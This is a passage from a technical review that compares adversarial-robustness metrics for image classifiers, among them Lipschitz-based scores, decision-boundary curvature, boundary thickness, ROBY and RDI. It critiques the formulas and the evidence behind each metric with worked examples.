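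Later methods have narrowed the gap. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a bound that is provably better than the product, but lists its reliance on the slope over the whole input space as a limitation. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) explains that constraining the network's slope by design makes the bound much tighter. This approach can't score existing networks that were trained without the constraint.

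### Toolkits and newer estimators

Version 1.0.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes CLEVER for both a chosen rival class and any rival class. It also includes a much simpler score called loss sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x L(x_i, y_i)\|_2,$$

where yᵢ is the label of the image xᵢ. Nicolae and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, for which a smaller value means a smoother function. But it averages the slope at the test images themselves and never looks for steeper points nearby.

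Their description also refers to the gradients of the logits, but the formula uses the gradient of the loss, which has the rescaling problem described earlier. Multiplying the logits of the cat picture from the first section by ten would shrink the cat–dog part of its loss gradient by a factor of about 57,000 without moving the boundary.

*A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) criticised CLEVER as slow and often incorrect, and proposed the Adversarial Converging Time Score, which uses the slope in the direction of an attack. The score is the gap between the predicted class and a rival, divided by the speed at which the attack closes it. If the gap is 1.5 and shrinks by 3 per unit of distance, the score is 0.5. Computing the score takes far fewer gradients than CLEVER, but the result depends on the attack. If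 the attack seems to make no progress towards any rival class, the image gets the maximum score, so masked gradients can inflate this score too.

CLEVER remains a standard reference. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) both present it as the way to estimate local slope with extreme value theory.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes guaranteed upper bounds on the slope around a single input, for regions with radii from 1/256 to 1/2, and compares them with the failure rate under attacks of the same size. The bounds and failure rates followed the same pattern across two networks, one trained conventionally and one trained with a penalty on its slope. This is an easy test because the penalty acts directly on the slope, and it doesn't show whether the bounds could rank networks with different kinds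 of defence.

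## Measuring the curvature of the boundary itself

Most of the scores described so far can differ between two networks with the same decision boundary, because the scores also depend on the scale or the common level of the logits. The curvature of the boundary depends only on where the boundary lies, but it is harder to measure. One first has to find a point on the boundary, which requires an adversarial attack, and then work out how the surface bends there in thousands of directions.

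### The shape operator

The boundary between an image's true class and one rival class is where F, the rival's logit minus the true class's logit, equals zero. F is negative at a correctly classified image. At a boundary point, the gradient of F is perpendicular to the boundary, and every direction perpendicular to the gradient is tangent to the boundary.

A small step of length s along such a direction v (a vector of length one) doesn't change F to first order. To second order, F changes by ½s²·vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian of F. To return to F = 0, one has to move back across the boundary by that amount divided by the slope. The boundary therefore departs from its tangent plane by ½κs², where

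$$\kappa(v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

At a small distance s from the point of contact, a circle of radius R departs from its tangent by about s²/(2R), so a boundary with curvature κ bends like a circle of radius 1/|κ|. With this sign convention, κ is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, partly surrounding it, and negative where it bends away.

In d dimensions there are d − 1 perpendicular directions along the boundary. Restricting H to these directions and dividing by the slope gives a matrix called the shape operator. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and their average is the mean curvature. A boundary point for a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 principal curvatures.

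For example, suppose the true class occupies a disc of radius r, with F(x) = |x|² − r². On the circle, the gradient has length 2r and the Hessian is twice the identity matrix, so κ = 2/(2r) = 1/r, which is the curvature of a circle of radius r. For 10F, the gradient and the Hessian are both ten times larger, so κ is still 1/r. The Hessian alone isn't enough to tell a small circle from a large one, because it is the same for every r.

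The restriction to directions along the boundary also matters, because F can curve across a boundary that is flat. For example, F = exp(x₁) − 1 is zero only on the straight line x₁ = 0, where its second derivative is 1 across the line and 0 along it.

The mean curvature is a poor summary of the principal curvatures. A saddle with principal curvatures of 5 and −5 has a mean curvature of zero. If one of 3,071 principal curvatures is 10 and the rest are zero, the mean is only 0.003.

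### Boundaries made of flat pieces

The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at edges, so the Hessian does not capture any of its bending. Together, though, the pieces can approximate almost any curved surface. *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) constructs ReLU networks whose boundaries approximate a smooth surface, with more layers giving a closer fit.

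One way around the problem is to use a smooth activation function, usually ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and exp(x) − 1 for negative ones. Its second derivative jumps at zero but its slope is continuous, so the Hessian accounts for all the bending. The drawback is that this requires training a new network, whose boundary may differ from the ReLU network's.

The alternative is to measure how much the gradient turns over a step of finite length. For example, a regular 100-sided polygon inscribed in a circle of radius 1 has sides 0.063 long and turns by 0.063 radians at each corner. Over a step of 0.5, the turn divided by the step length is about 1, which is the curvature of the circle. Over a step of 0.001, the result is usually 0, but it is 63 if the step crosses a corner. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, point out that their curvature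 values, and those in the earlier work they build on, come from finite steps.

### Early findings on sign and direction

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured principal curvatures for two small CIFAR-10 networks at the boundary point nearest each of 1,000 images. Most curvatures were close to zero, but a few were clearly positive or negative. The average was negative, so on the whole the boundary bent away from the image.

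An adversarial example lies just across the boundary, where the boundary's curvature has the opposite sign. The sign of the mean curvature alone separated original images from altered ones in 93% to 97% of cases. The method worked less well on larger perturbations because it relies on the image being close to the boundary.

The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and condensed them into 200 shared ones. The boundary was also strongly curved along these shared directions near images they had not used. For one of the networks, the part of an adversarial change that lay within the shared directions averaged 64% of the change's length, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two images.

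Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, used positive curvature to explain why a single small perturbation can fool a network on most images. Suppose an image is 0.1 away from a flat boundary. Moving the image parallel to the boundary never crosses it. If the boundary instead bends towards the image with a radius of 1, a move of 0.44 in the same direction crosses it, and with a radius of 0.2, a move of 0.17 is enough. The nearest boundary point is 0.1 away in all three cases. At this fixed distance, higher curvature lets small moves in more directions cross the boundary, and a direction that works for many images gives a universal perturbation.

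They tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network by drawing random vectors from the positively curved directions of 100 images. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, although they were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The average curvature can still be negative, because only a few of the 3,071 directions have to be positively curved.

Jetley and colleagues found that the network also relies on these directions to classify ordinary images. Moving an image along a positively curved direction pushed it into a particular class, almost regardless of what the image showed. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to an image of a deer made one CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog. Moving along flat directions had little effect. Suppressing the network's response to the curved directions improved robustness somewhat but reduced accuracy,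 so a perfectly flat boundary may not be a sensible goal.

These studies compared directions within a network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues supported the claim that robust networks have flatter boundaries with a plot of the Hessian of the loss. That Hessian changes with the network's confidence and includes curvature across the boundary, so it doesn't measure the boundary's own shape.

### Distances and curvatures in 2026

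In November 2026, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues published direct measurements of boundary curvature in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two CIFAR-10 architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. The adversarial training used a perturbation size of 0.5.

For each image, their algorithm searches for the smallest change that causes any misclassification while keeping pixel values within range. It then repeats the search, allowing only changes at right angles to those already found, until it has 50 directions. Each search minimizes the length of the change, multiplied by an adjustable weight, plus the reciprocal of the cross-entropy loss. As with any attack, the distances found are only upper bounds on the true minimum distances.

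They used 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks when the attacker may use only the first direction or only the tenth.

| Length of change (ℓ2) | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
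| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Each figure equals the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that resisted the change, so the standard errors are up to about 5 points. Interpolating between the rows gives a mean distance of roughly 0.12 for the ordinary network and 0.9 for the adversarially trained one. (The abstract has boundary distances falling after adversarial training, which must be a slip.)

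For the ordinary network, each of the 100 images had at least ten perpendicular directions in which the boundary was less than 0.5 away. The distance grew slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction. Paiton and colleagues also searched along 100 random combinations of these directions for each image, and the boundary was seldom much farther away than along the directions themselves. For the adversarially trained network, the distances varied even less.

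They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions. This contradicts the ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. They attribute the protrusion idea to "Yu et al. 2019", a paper by Tao Yu and colleagues on detecting adversarial images, not the work on ψ by Fuxun Yu and colleagues. The regions are large compared with a point or a spike, but 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions.

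To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with ELU activations. The choice of activation hardly changed accuracy, with or without an attack. They used 50 images and ten directions for each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the ordinary network, the mean curvature tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found nine years earlier.

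Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and at points between two test images. In both networks, the boundary curved more along the directions the attack had found than along random directions. The difference between the networks was also larger along the attack's directions, so a score based on random directions would miss much of the effect.

Training method mattered more than architecture. The two ordinary networks had almost the same distances despite their different sizes. The adversarially trained WideResNet-70 had somewhat larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but this gap was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The curvature results were also similar for the two architectures. However, both are residual networks, and the curvature results for WideResNet-70 come from only ten images. Results on MNIST were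 broadly similar and varied little between five training runs.

Adversarial training also increased the variety of wrong classes near an image, for eight of the ten classes with ResNet-50 and six of the ten with WideResNet-70. The shape operator describes the boundary between the true class and one wrong class at a time. Where the regions of two wrong classes meet at the edge of the true class's region, that edge has a corner that the principal curvatures don't measure. A region with flatter sides could therefore have more corners.

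### Errors in the formulas

Paiton and colleagues also criticised the formulas in earlier work. One valid complaint is that some of these formulas, including the one in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 2017 study, omit the division by the slope. The omission is harmless for comparing directions at a single boundary point, but it makes comparisons between networks depend on the scale of the logits, as the example of F and 10F shows.

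Paiton and colleagues also criticize a standard method for restricting the Hessian to directions along the boundary, which multiplies it on both sides by the matrix P = I − nnᵀ, where n is the gradient scaled to length one. They tested two versions of this formula on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r, and reported errors for both.

The version that scales the gradient, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, had average errors between 0.01 and 5. Each of these errors is exactly 1/(dr), where d is the number of dimensions, because the method produces a d-by-d matrix with one extra eigenvalue, a zero for the direction across the boundary. The other d − 1 eigenvalues are correct, so discarding the zero makes the formula agree with the definition above.

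The other version, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, uses the gradient without scaling it. The formula is wrong as printed, but it doesn't produce errors as large as those Paiton and colleagues reported, which reached 150,000. On a circle of radius 1, it gives the correct value of 1 along the circle and a false value of 9 across it. The average error is therefore 4, while Paiton and colleagues list 24.

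Apart from rounding, the reported figures for all nine spheres match a calculation that subtracts the squared length of the gradient from every entry of the identity matrix, instead of subtracting the matrix ∇F∇Fᵀ. The extreme errors therefore probably come from a mistake in the test program. The early findings about which directions are curved, and with which sign, probably still hold.

### Estimates from predicted classes alone

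Two pairs of networks are too few to show whether boundary curvature ranks defences correctly. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) compared many more networks, most of them from RobustBench, a public library of defended models that lists their accuracies under AutoAttack.

Sun's method, dynamic curvature estimation, uses only the class the network predicts at each point, so it works for ReLU networks and masked gradients don't affect it. It starts with an image and a point on the boundary, takes a two-dimensional slice through both, and finds a second boundary point on the slice. It then assumes that the boundary between the two points is an arc of a circle. Each possible circle has a point closest to the image, and the method searches along the line of these points until it meets the real boundary, which determines the circle. The curvature is one divided by the circle's radius,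 without a sign.

As printed, Sun's formula measures lengths in units of the current distance between the image and the boundary, so it gives curvature multiplied by that distance. A value of 1 means that the radius of the circle equals the distance. Sun reported logarithms. These must be natural logarithms, because Sun discarded estimates above 1,000 and some of the averages exceed 3, the base-10 logarithm of 1,000. The table converts them back and shows the nearest and farthest of five distance ranges, which are 1–2 and 5–6 for CIFAR-10 and 30–40 and 70–80 for ImageNet. Each defended network appears under the norm of the attacks it was trained to resist.

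| Network | Accuracy under attack | Curvature × distance, nearest range | Curvature × distance, farthest range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 defence | 66.4% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 defence | 78.8% | 0.036 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 defence | 83.7% | 0.044 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ defence | 54.9% | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ defence | 57.1% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
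| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ defence | 59.6% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ defence | 67.7% | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0% | 26 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ defence | 26.2% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ defence | 29.2% | 2.2 | 11 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ defence | 35.0% | 1.2 | 8.2 |

The ordinary networks have by far the most curved boundaries on both datasets. Sun also concluded that curvature tracks the exact level of robustness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Twelve pairs of defended networks share a dataset and a norm. In the nearest distance range, the more robust network has the flatter boundary in eight of these pairs, and chance would give six. The most robust ℓ2 network has a more curved boundary than the second most robust in all five distance ranges.

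Sun also tested three ImageNet networks that withstand common corruptions such as noise and blur. They scored between 15 and 18 in the nearest range, compared with 26 for the ordinary network, but their scores did not correspond to how robust they were to corruptions.

The choice of boundary affects the score more than any of the defences. The scores in the table are for the boundary with one chosen target class. When Sun let the attack accept any wrong class, the ordinary ImageNet network's score in the nearest range fell from 26 to 0.4, which is lower than the best defended network's 1.2 on its targeted boundary. The flatter boundary is also easier to attack, because the attack succeeds with any wrong class.

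The curvature estimates are rough because the slice should contain the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the method has to guess this direction from a few predictions. In a test on CIFAR-10, the guess was typically 38° to 48° off within the slice. A slice tilted away from the perpendicular makes the surface look more curved, by a factor of two at 60°. This may be why the estimates fell when Sun used more predictions for the guess, though Sun's explanation is that a better guess leads towards a flatter region.

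The same test gave average scores of 4.4 to 6.0 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at distances between 1 and 2, compared with 0.53 in the main results. Sun did not explain the difference, which is larger than most of the gaps between networks in the table.

The ImageNet figures also describe a part of the boundary far from the images. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 30 means a typical change of 20 brightness steps in every pixel value. In the CLEVER experiments, attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks needed to move an image a distance of only 0.2 to 0.6.

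### Distance and curvature change together

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data and also flattens it, so a correlation between flatness and robustness doesn't show that flatness causes robustness. Theory suggests that both changes have the same cause. In a two-class problem, the share of inputs that a perturbation of size ε can push across the boundary is roughly ε times the length of the boundary times the density of data along it. Adversarial training therefore favours a short boundary that runs through regions with little data. Shortening the boundary straightens its bends, and moving it into those regions increases its distance from the data.

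Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) made part of this argument rigorous in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*. They proved that, for small budgets, a modified form of adversarial training approximates a weighted mean curvature flow, a process that straightens the curved parts of a surface. They suggest that adversarial training may work because it locally minimises the length of the boundary.

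*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far adversarial training moves the boundary from the most accurate one. The shift is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. For ε = 0.01, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.1 times their constants. Both papers assume classifiers that can take any shape, so the results are only a guide to what a real network does.

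The distance to the boundary also directly limits its curvature. Paiton and colleagues note that, at the point nearest to an image, the boundary can't bend towards the image with a radius smaller than the distance between them. The positive curvature there is therefore at most one divided by that distance. At the mean distances estimated above, the limit is about 8 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.1 for the adversarially trained one, so some of the flattening is unavoidable once the boundary has moved away. This limit doesn't apply to negative curvatures or to points farther along the boundary.

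Scale has a similar effect. If training only magnified the surroundings of each image eightfold, distances would be eight times as large and curvatures one-eighth as large, but the shape would be unchanged. Curvature multiplied by distance is a fairer comparison because magnification doesn't affect it. Sun's scores are of this kind, and the defended networks still score well below the ordinary ones.

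But Sun compared networks at equal distances, which puts the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a disadvantage. Its nearest boundary is only about 0.1 away, so a point at a distance of 1 to 2 is already far beyond it. For a defended network, the same point may be close to the nearest boundary. The ordinary network scored 0.19 on its targeted boundary at distances below 1. Four of the seven defended networks scored between 0.15 and 0.19 at distances of 1 to 2, so roughly matching the networks in this way removes nearly all of the difference for those four. The other three scored below 0.05 and do seem to have flatter boundaries.

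Boundary curvature also has a practical weakness as a robustness score. The measurement starts from a boundary point found by an attack, so the tester already knows the distance to that point, which limits how robust the prediction can be. Curvature adds information about other directions, which matters for universal perturbations and random noise. To test whether flatness itself helps, researchers have to change the curvature directly, as they do when they penalise it during training, and see whether the boundary moves farther from the input.

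## Scores based on boundary thickness and class separation

The scores in this section measure different things, although papers often call them "decision boundary" metrics. Boundary thickness mostly measures how gradually the output probabilities change near the boundary, which is a form of smoothness. ROBY and RDI measure how well the network separates the classes in its internal features. None of the formulas uses a derivative, and only boundary thickness requires an attack to compute.

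### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who measured Lipschitz constants. They take a line segment between two inputs, x_r and x_s, which the network assigns to classes i and j. Let g be the softmax probability of class i minus that of class j. The thickness is the expected length of the part of the segment where g lies between two chosen values, α and β:

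$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|x_r - x_s\| \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < g(x(t)) < \beta\}\,dt\right].$$

Here x(t) runs along the segment, and the indicator **1** equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. If a segment has length 2 and g lies in the range on 15% of it, that segment contributes 0.3. Yang and colleagues mostly used α = 0 and β = 0.75.

For a linear classifier with two classes, g is 0 where the two logits are equal and 0.75 where they differ by ln 7, or about 1.95. A segment perpendicular to the boundary that covers this whole range has a thickness of 1.95 divided by the slope. If the image's margin is below 1.95, the segment starts inside the range. The thickness is then the margin divided by the slope, which is the distance to the boundary.

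| Slope | Margin | Distance to the boundary | Thickness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.097 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.97 |

The top three rows describe the same classifier with its logits multiplied by 1, 10 and 0.1. This scaling doesn't move the boundary, but the thickness varies by a factor of 26. The bottom row has the same thickness as the top one, although its image is four times as far from the boundary. At β = 0.75, thickness therefore mainly measures slope near the boundary and depends on the scale of the logits.

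Yang and colleagues proved that thickness equals the smallest distance from any image to the boundary when β = 1, x_s is the nearest boundary point, and the minimum over the data replaces the average.

### The endpoints come from an attack

The result depends on the choice of segments. Yang and colleagues started each one at a random training image and ended it at an adversarial example made with a 20-step ℓ2 PGD attack aimed at a random wrong class. They checked 128 points along each segment and averaged over 320 images.

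They also tried measuring thickness along a segment between two training images from different classes, which takes less computation. Such a segment usually crosses the boundary at a slant, which makes the boundary look thicker. For a linear classifier, a segment 80° from the perpendicular would make the measured thickness almost six times too large. Fawzi and colleagues note that the smallest change that alters a prediction meets the boundary at a right angle. Using an adversarial example as the endpoint therefore largely avoids this error. The measured values were indeed much larger with pairs of images, but the ranking of the training methods stayed the same.

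Another problem with arbitrary endpoints is that the output can swing back and forth between two classes. Suppose g falls steadily from 1 to −1 along a segment of length 1. It lies between 0 and 0.75 on 37.5% of the segment, so the thickness is 0.375, and it crosses the boundary halfway along. If g instead changes three times as fast, falling to −1, rising to 1 and falling to −1 again, the thickness is still 0.375, but the first crossing is only a sixth of the way along. An attack would probably stop near that first crossing, which is why Yang and colleagues preferred adversarial endpoints.

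So thickness depends on the attack, and a failed attack can distort it. When an attack fails, both ends of the segment belong to the same class. The definition then compares that class with itself, so g is zero everywhere on the segment and the segment adds nothing to the thickness. Taken literally, the definition gives a thickness of zero to the images that best resist attack.

This could matter for adversarially trained networks. Yang and colleagues measured them with an attack of length 2.0 on normalised images, or about 0.4 in ordinary pixel units. The mean distance to the boundary was roughly 0.9 for Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50. If Yang and colleagues' networks were similar, many of the segments ended before reaching the boundary.

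### Thickness compared with robustness

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues compared networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with weight decay, and with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Across several architectures, mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, was also highest with mixup and lowest without weight decay.

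The table shows how well ResNet-18 resists attacks when trained with mixup and with "noisy mixup", a variant that also blends images with pure noise and makes the boundary even thicker.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Mixup | Noisy mixup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Corrupted images | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial examples made against another network | 46.3% | 78.0% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 6.3% | 25.7% |
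| PGD, 8/255 | 2.0% | 11.7% |

Noisy mixup does better on every test except unaltered images, but its score of 11.7% is still poor. The ordinary mixup network has almost no robustness at 8/255, even though mixup thickened the boundary. Weight decay and blended labels both discourage extreme logits, and smaller logits increase the thickness without moving the boundary. Some of the differences in thickness may therefore reflect confidence rather than robustness.

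The evidence is better within adversarial training. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in 16 ways, varying the learning rate, two penalties on the weights, the length of training, and cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Under attack, the networks with thicker boundaries tended to have higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

The average distance to the boundary, approximated by setting β = 1, did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones. This is surprising, because distance determines whether an attack can succeed. It probably happened because distance was measured on training images. An overfitted network can have a boundary far from its training images and still fail on new ones. The attack's fixed length also limits the distances that can be measured. So the comparison doesn't show that thickness is better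 than distance measured properly on test images.

### ROBY

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, wanted a score that needs no attack at all. They pass ordinary test images through the network and record each image's feature vector, the internal representation from which the output layer computes the classes. For each class they calculate the centre of its feature vectors and their average distance a from that centre. The score for classes i and j is

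$$\mathrm{ROBY}_{ij} = a_i + a_j - d_{ij},$$

where d is the distance between the two centres. (One of their printed formulas reverses the sign of the within-class terms, but their algorithm uses this version.) If the average distances are 1 and 1 and the centres are 5 apart, the result is −3. They normalise the results and average them over all pairs of classes. A lower ROBY means tighter, better separated classes, so it is a measure of separation, and they expected it to mean more robustness.

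The ROBY experiments covered ten architectures on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing): DenseNet, two versions of MobileNet, two of ResNet, two of Inception, AlexNet, SqueezeNet and LeNet. All the networks had ordinary training. ROBY's correlation with PGD's success rate was 0.89 to 0.97 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.97 to 0.98 for ℓ2 attacks. ROBY took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 16 to 31 seconds for PGD.

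These correlations look strong, but they cover only undefended networks. Chen and colleagues also calculated ROBY after adversarial training. The table shows five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | ROBY, ordinary training | ROBY, adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet101 | 0.209 | 0.206 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.348 | 0.357 |
| ResNet50 | 0.414 | 0.413 |
| AlexNet | 0.485 | 0.407 |
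| SqueezeNet | 0.627 | 0.600 |

Adversarial training lowered ROBY for 29 of the 30 networks across the three datasets, as it should. But on CIFAR-10 it changed the score by at most 0.08, while the choice of architecture changed it by up to 0.42. The undefended ResNet101 scores far better than the adversarially trained SqueezeNet, so ROBY is a poor way to tell whether a network has a working defence. In Paiton and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture did.

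### RDI

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, argued that ROBY's normalisation makes its scores incomparable between networks. They describe it as min-max scaling within each network, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. Pair scores of −3, −2 and −1 then become 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.5. Pair scores of 1, 2 and 3, which would mean heavily overlapping classes, scale to the same values. If this description is right, the final score is the same in both cases, and ROBY's high correlations are hard to explain.

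Their Robustness Difference Index (RDI) avoids the normalisation. IntraD is the average distance of feature vectors from the centre of their own class, and InterD is the average distance of the class centres from the centre of all classes. Then

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\mathrm{InterD} - \mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD}, \mathrm{IntraD})}.$$

With an InterD of 10 and an IntraD of 4, RDI is 0.6. RDI ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning better separation. Multiplying all features by a constant doesn't change RDI. Like ROBY, it groups images by the class the network predicts.

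Song and colleagues compared RDI with the average success rate of four attacks on AlexNet, two ResNets, two DenseNets and MobileNetV2. For Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they added a vision transformer (ViT). Three of the attacks, PGD, RFGSM and Carlini-Wagner, used gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, used random search instead. They used SirenAttack, which alters audio, for five speech recognition networks.

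They did not print correlation coefficients, but their scores are enough to calculate rank correlations with accuracy under attack. A value of 1 means that a score ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy under attack does, and −1 means the reverse order. The signs for ROBY are reversed because a lower ROBY score is better.

| Dataset | Networks | RDI | ROBY | Ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
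| MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 1.00 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Speech commands | 5 | 1.00 | −0.60 | −0.40 |

RDI ranks the networks perfectly on all six datasets, while ROBY does badly on four of them. But on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary accuracy ranks the networks about as well as RDI does. The perturbation budget on those two datasets was only 0.01, and Song and colleagues counted images the network already misclassified as successful attacks, so the other datasets are better evidence for RDI.

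The bigger problem is the attacks. On MNIST, under PGD with a budget of 0.3, an undefended ResNet101 kept 49% accuracy, while the undefended networks of Yu and colleagues kept less than 4%. Square Attack also beat PGD on all six MNIST networks, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

On CIFAR-10, PGD had a nominal budget of 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025, so apart from any random start, it could change a pixel by at most 0.025, a quarter of the budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack also ran for only ten steps. Networks that seem to differ in robustness under such attacks might all fail under stronger ones.

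The two papers rank the robustness of architectures differently. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found ResNet101 the most robust of ten architectures and AlexNet seventh. Song and colleagues found AlexNet the most robust of six and ResNet101 fifth. Each paper reports that its own score matches its robustness ranking perfectly, but those rankings may mostly reflect details of training and attack settings.

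RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, against 133 seconds for PGD. ROBY was nearly as fast as RDI with ten classes, but on Tiny-ImageNet, where it has to process 19,900 pairs of classes, it took 220 seconds, against 9 for RDI. However, a two-minute attack is rarely the slowest part of developing a network.

### Separated features, fragile inputs

ROBY and RDI measure distances between feature vectors, but an attacker changes the input. A network with one input x could have a single feature that is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. Every feature vector would equal its class centre, so IntraD would be zero and RDI would be 1, the highest possible value. However, an input of x = 0.001 would change class if x decreased by just over 0.001.

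Robustness depends on how strongly the network amplifies a change on its way from input to features. Suppose an image's features must move 5 units to change the prediction. If the network multiplies changes by 50 in its most sensitive input direction, an attack needs a change of length 0.1. If it multiplies them by 5, the attack needs a change of length 1. ROBY and RDI can still be identical for the two networks. In the safe radius γ/L, separation scores measure something like the margin γ but leave out the slope L, whereas Lipschitz scores often measure the slope but leave out the margin.

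The averages also do not measure the worst case. A network may be very sensitive to changes in only a few input directions, and unaltered feature vectors do not show which ones.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, showed that real networks can reach a nearly ideal arrangement for a separation score, called neural collapse. When training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, the feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point. The class centres, measured from their common centre, spread out until all pairs are equally far apart. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96°.

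In one experiment, a ResNet18 and a VGG network were trained on CIFAR-10 until neural collapse occurred, meaning that the feature vectors of each class clustered tightly around the class's centre. Random noise of similar size to an attack barely disturbed these clusters. But a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 cut accuracy to 0%, and the feature vectors of attacked images jumped from their own class to near the centre of another. So good class separation on the training set doesn't imply robustness.

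Neural collapse isn't necessary for robustness either. Adversarial training produced it on both unaltered and attacked training images, but TRADES, which also produces robust networks, did not. The spread within classes was about ten times as large with TRADES as with adversarial training.

The choice of images also matters. Su and colleagues found that collapse did not carry over to test images, and that robust training made test images even less collapsed. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that adversarial training raised RDI for almost every network. RDI groups images by predicted class, so a misclassified image doesn't count towards the spread of its true class, which may explain some of the difference.

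The distortion seems to build up in the later layers. Su and colleagues built simple classifiers that assign an image to the nearest class centre in a given layer. In early layers of ordinarily trained networks, these classifiers labelled about 40% of attacked images correctly. However, the attacks targeted the whole network, so this result doesn't measure how well an early-layer classifier would resist an attack aimed at it.

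### Populated decision regions

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, counted regions instead of measuring distances. For each image, they recorded which units in the layer just before the output were positive and which were negative. Two images lie in the same region if they have the same pattern of signs. The populated region set (PRS) contains every region with at least one training image, and the PRS ratio is the number of these regions divided by the number of training images.

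If 50,000 training images fall into 350 regions, the ratio of regions to images is 0.007. If almost every image has its own region, the ratio is close to 1. A low ratio means the network represents many images in the same way, so the ratio is another measure of how tightly classes cluster, not of smoothness or distance in input space.

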